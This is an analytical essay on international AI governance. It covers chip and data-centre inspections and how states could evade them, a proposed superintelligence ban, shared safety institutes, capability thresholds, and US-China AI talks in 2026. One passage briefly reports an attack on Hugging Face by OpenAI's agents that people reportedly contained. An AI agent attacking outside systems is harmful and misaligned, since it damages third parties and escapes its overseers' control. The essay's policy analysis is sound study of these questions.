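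The main objection to inspections is that the countries that matter most would be the hardest to persuade to accept them. Each would worry that others were secretly cheating and that foreign inspectors would learn too much. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. The record with other weapons is mixed, since the Chemical Weapons Convention got inspectors after fraught negotiations and the Biological Weapons Convention never got any.

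Inspections also wouldn't end a race by themselves. Two governments could admit every inspector and keep racing within the rules, and each would have a clearer idea of how close the other was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge can make the side that is ahead less careful if it fears being overtaken.

### What could inspectors check?

During the Cold War, each superpower could count many of the other's missiles with its own satellites. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a frontier model or serving adverts. To learn that, inspectors would need to enter the building or get information from the machines.

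| What they would check | How | How a country could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Use many small sites, or describe a site as ordinary cloud computing |
| Chip stocks | Manufacturers' sales records, counts on site | Smuggle chips, or make them at home |
| Declared training runs | Records from the chips, repeating parts of the run | Train on chips that nobody has declared |
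| Copies of model weights | No reliable method | Keep a copy on a few storage drives |
| Discoveries about how to train models | No reliable method | Keep them in researchers' heads |
| Human control of weapons | No method that keeps military systems secret | Let officers approve whatever the machine recommends |

The first two are possible now, at least roughly. The third needs equipment and agreements that don't exist yet. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, whose work Ho and colleagues cite, has proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and that the owner keep records of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask which declared run each fingerprint came from, then repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether they got nearly the same weights.

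They wouldn't need to look at many chips. If a fraction f of the chips in a data centre are doing something forbidden and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of missing every one is about:

(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them, so f is 0.01. Inspectors who examined 300 chips would miss the secret run 5% of the time. If the owner used just 100 chips, the same inspection would miss it about 74% of the time. But even if each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100 of them would take more than six years to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

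All this works only for chips that inspectors know about. With 100,000 undeclared chips of the same speed, a country could reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's plan, in under four months. Those chips would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide in one building but easier to hide if the chips are spread across twenty. Counting chips from the factory onwards therefore matters at least as much as inspecting data centres, but the counting gets harder as China makes more of its own.

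Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might let inspectors examine large training runs closely without learning the secrets behind them. This would greatly ease the fear of spying. Both sides would still have to trust the monitoring software, and each would presumably want to write it itself.

### A ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti helped write the MAGIC proposal for a single world laboratory. He now runs ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. In June 2026 he argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence. He sees no solution to the alignment problem on the horizon, so he thinks a country that built superintelligence first would lose along with everyone else.

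Under Miotti's plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members would ensure that nobody was building it on their territory, and would use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence against outsiders who tried. Monitoring would rely on the fact that few companies make advanced chips and that the data centres are large. Miotti points out that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

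A ban would address the race by removing what countries are competing for, whereas a laboratory would share it. Under a ban, countries would also give up less than if they abandoned frontier AI altogether, which Goldstein and Salib think the United States and China would never do. In principle, they could keep the medicines and the coding assistants.

The rule would be hard to write, though, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. A treaty would have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the size of training runs. A low limit would forbid useful models, but a high one might not stop the run that produces superintelligence.

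Any limit would also become less effective over time. Miotti expects that within a few years the resources needed could become too small to monitor. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, which many companies and some criminals could afford. A ban might therefore be most useful for giving safety researchers more time.

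Miotti answers political doubts about a ban on superintelligence by pointing out that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty a little too much credit, because deterrence also did a lot to prevent nuclear war. The treaty has also survived four more countries getting nuclear weapons, but if Miotti is right about the danger, a single country building superintelligence might be enough to end a ban.

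### Sharing only the safety work

Ho and colleagues also describe an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have plenty of compute and engineers, and access to frontier models through agreements with the companies that build them. Leading researchers would study how to make models reliable and hard to misuse. The project would publish its safety findings, and members could share or cheaply license anything with commercial value.

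A smaller project could take safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, where they may be most useful. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold jobs in both places. Access is a bigger worry, because a researcher who can study a model closely may be able to copy its weights or work out how to build another. The risk depends on the work, since people can test a model for dangerous abilities over the internet without seeing its weights. Studying what happens inside the model requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model.

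A safety project that included China would have a harder time. Its supporters point to a Cold War precedent, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which Washington and Moscow set up near Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from East and West could study problems such as energy, population and the environment together. In The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposes a similar institute for AI safety that Washington and Beijing would fund together. If that were too ambitious, each could fund safety research at home and send its scientists to an annual joint conference.

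He says officials also worried about spying at IIASA, but it never became a major problem because the institute did no secret research. He thinks the same would hold for AI, since researchers publish most of their work on alignment. They do publish many of their methods, but much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. An institute that did only open research would be safe to join, but it would often be working on outdated problems.

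IIASA is a better precedent than the space station in one respect, because the two superpowers founded it while they were still enemies and the United States was fighting in Vietnam. But they did so during a thaw, in 1972, the year of their first big arms control agreements. When relations worsened, the Reagan administration cut off American government funding. The institute survived and still does research today. A small institute is easy to start and fairly easy to keep going, partly because little depends on it, but IIASA is not generally credited with ending the arms race.

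### Common standards and early warnings

Companies and governments could also agree on how to test models and when to tell each other about accidents, without sharing any models. Some companies already publish answers to questions about how they manage risk, under a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima talks. The filings in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* include a question about how a company finds risks before it releases a model. Companies write the answers themselves, so they will tend to describe their precautions favourably.

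The industry's requests became bolder in 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace, and in *AI policy window* OpenAI promised to push for international rules on when development should slow down or stop. In a separate statement, published after it paused training its most capable models in September, OpenAI complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its competitors are being equally careful. It wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only by showing that its safeguards were good enough.

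OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, whose square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. A model that predicted the text better would have a lower score. An outsider could check the score without seeing the weights, which is attractive for rivals. But the score depends on the text, so every model would have to be tested on the same text without having trained on it. A model can also become much more dangerous when its owner gives it tools or extra training, without getting any better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other tests as well, and would make the first threshold depend mainly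 on whether people could still monitor the model.

OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its competitors. That doesn't make the rules bad, but a voluntary standard among American companies would not slow a Chinese company or an American company that refused to sign.

Warnings about accidents are probably the easiest thing for the two governments to share. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University explains that if an AI system malfunctions and attacks a foreign network, the victim may have little time to find out whether the attack was deliberate. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in each government. One problem is that officials have the authority to handle a crisis, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for companies and universities.

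Xiao's example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which people reportedly contained with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This was a kind of cooperation, but it didn't require contact with anyone in Beijing.

### Which should come first?

Some campaigners for binding limits think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. In their view, it would make people safer only if the leading companies stopped competing and merged into one careful project, which won't happen. They think governments would more likely get a new laboratory that tried to catch up with the companies but stayed two or three generations behind, using up money and political attention without restraining anyone.

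These critics think the world lacks enforcement and political will rather than research. They argue that if a catastrophe is possible within a few years, governments should first agree on red lines, meaning things no developer may do, and then set up an inspectorate to check that developers comply. They say international rules usually develop in this order, and cite the nuclear and ozone treaties and the EU's AI Act.

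The AI Act fits reasonably well, since lawmakers passed it before officials had settled every technical threshold. The nuclear case is a counterexample, because governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, largely to promote civilian nuclear power, and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty eleven years later. The ozone case could support either side, because the first agreement, in 1985, mostly committed countries to do research and exchange information, and the binding cuts came two years later.

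The opposing view is that rivals have to work together before they will accept controls. De Luca-Baratta would begin with joint research and move on to treaties about testing and auditing as trust grew. Xiao would have a joint technical group meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and classifying risks, and expects the emergency contacts to develop into something more formal. Joint technical work also has a practical use, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both countries agree on how to measure them.

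Their argument about trust is weaker than their argument about methods. Decades of shared work on the space station did not make Russia or the United States noticeably more willing to limit weapons, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to missile inspections without first sharing a laboratory. The history of a nuclear test treaty supports the argument about methods. In 1974 the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States didn't ratify it at first, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured an explosion at each. The treaty came into force in 1990.

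That case suggests doing both at once. The political agreement came first but went unused until a small joint experiment showed how to check it. The scientists needed a few instruments and permission to travel, and neither side had to share its bomb designs. An equivalent for AI would be a joint project on how to verify a training run without exposing the model. The critics are probably right that a full laboratory is the wrong place to begin, but they conclude too quickly that research can wait.

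### What the two governments have begun

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results modest. The most important result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Neither side can check the other's compliance. The science agreement that the two governments renewed in December excludes AI, according to Roach.

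After Geneva, more than two years passed without official AI talks. Researchers kept meeting, and in April 2026 three American specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control. One of them, Mark Beall, had led AI strategy at a Pentagon AI centre. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report that they found a basis for structured talks. A few weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue.

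The US and China held the first session of their AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the two sides to hold another session by November. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so despite the dialogue's name, it isn't specifically about AI far more capable than people.

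Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of American aims shortly before the presidents' next meeting. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session, so the visible results come from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

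Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This is much broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. The agreement appears in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They also haven't said what counts as a major operation.

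Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This is a change of tone, since he was publicly rejecting guardrails two months earlier. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same summit he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate.

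China has put more of its effort into its own organisation. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai body founded in July, had grown from 29 members to 37 by November, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. It promises to spread the benefits of AI and to stop Western companies from monopolising them. This could help poorer countries, but the United States treats the organisation as a competitor to its own Pax Silica partnership, so it is unlikely to host a joint project between the two countries. Xiao also observes that Beijing has not publicly set out what it wants from the dialogue with Washington.

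The talks could lead to a system for exchanging warnings and, with luck, to common tests. They are hardly a step towards a joint laboratory, because nobody has offered to share money, staff, chips or models. American policy moved away from sharing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. This makes it much harder for Chinese scientists to use a laboratory's American chips over the internet. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before they met. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

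Even a laboratory shared only among allies looks further away, because Trump said after the trip that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, MacAskill's plan to put half of the project's data centres in other founding countries would have to wait for another president.

Bessent's exchange on testing is the most promising part, because the two countries could begin it without trusting each other much. Several leading Chinese companies publish their model weights, so American and Chinese engineers could test the same model together without either side revealing secrets.
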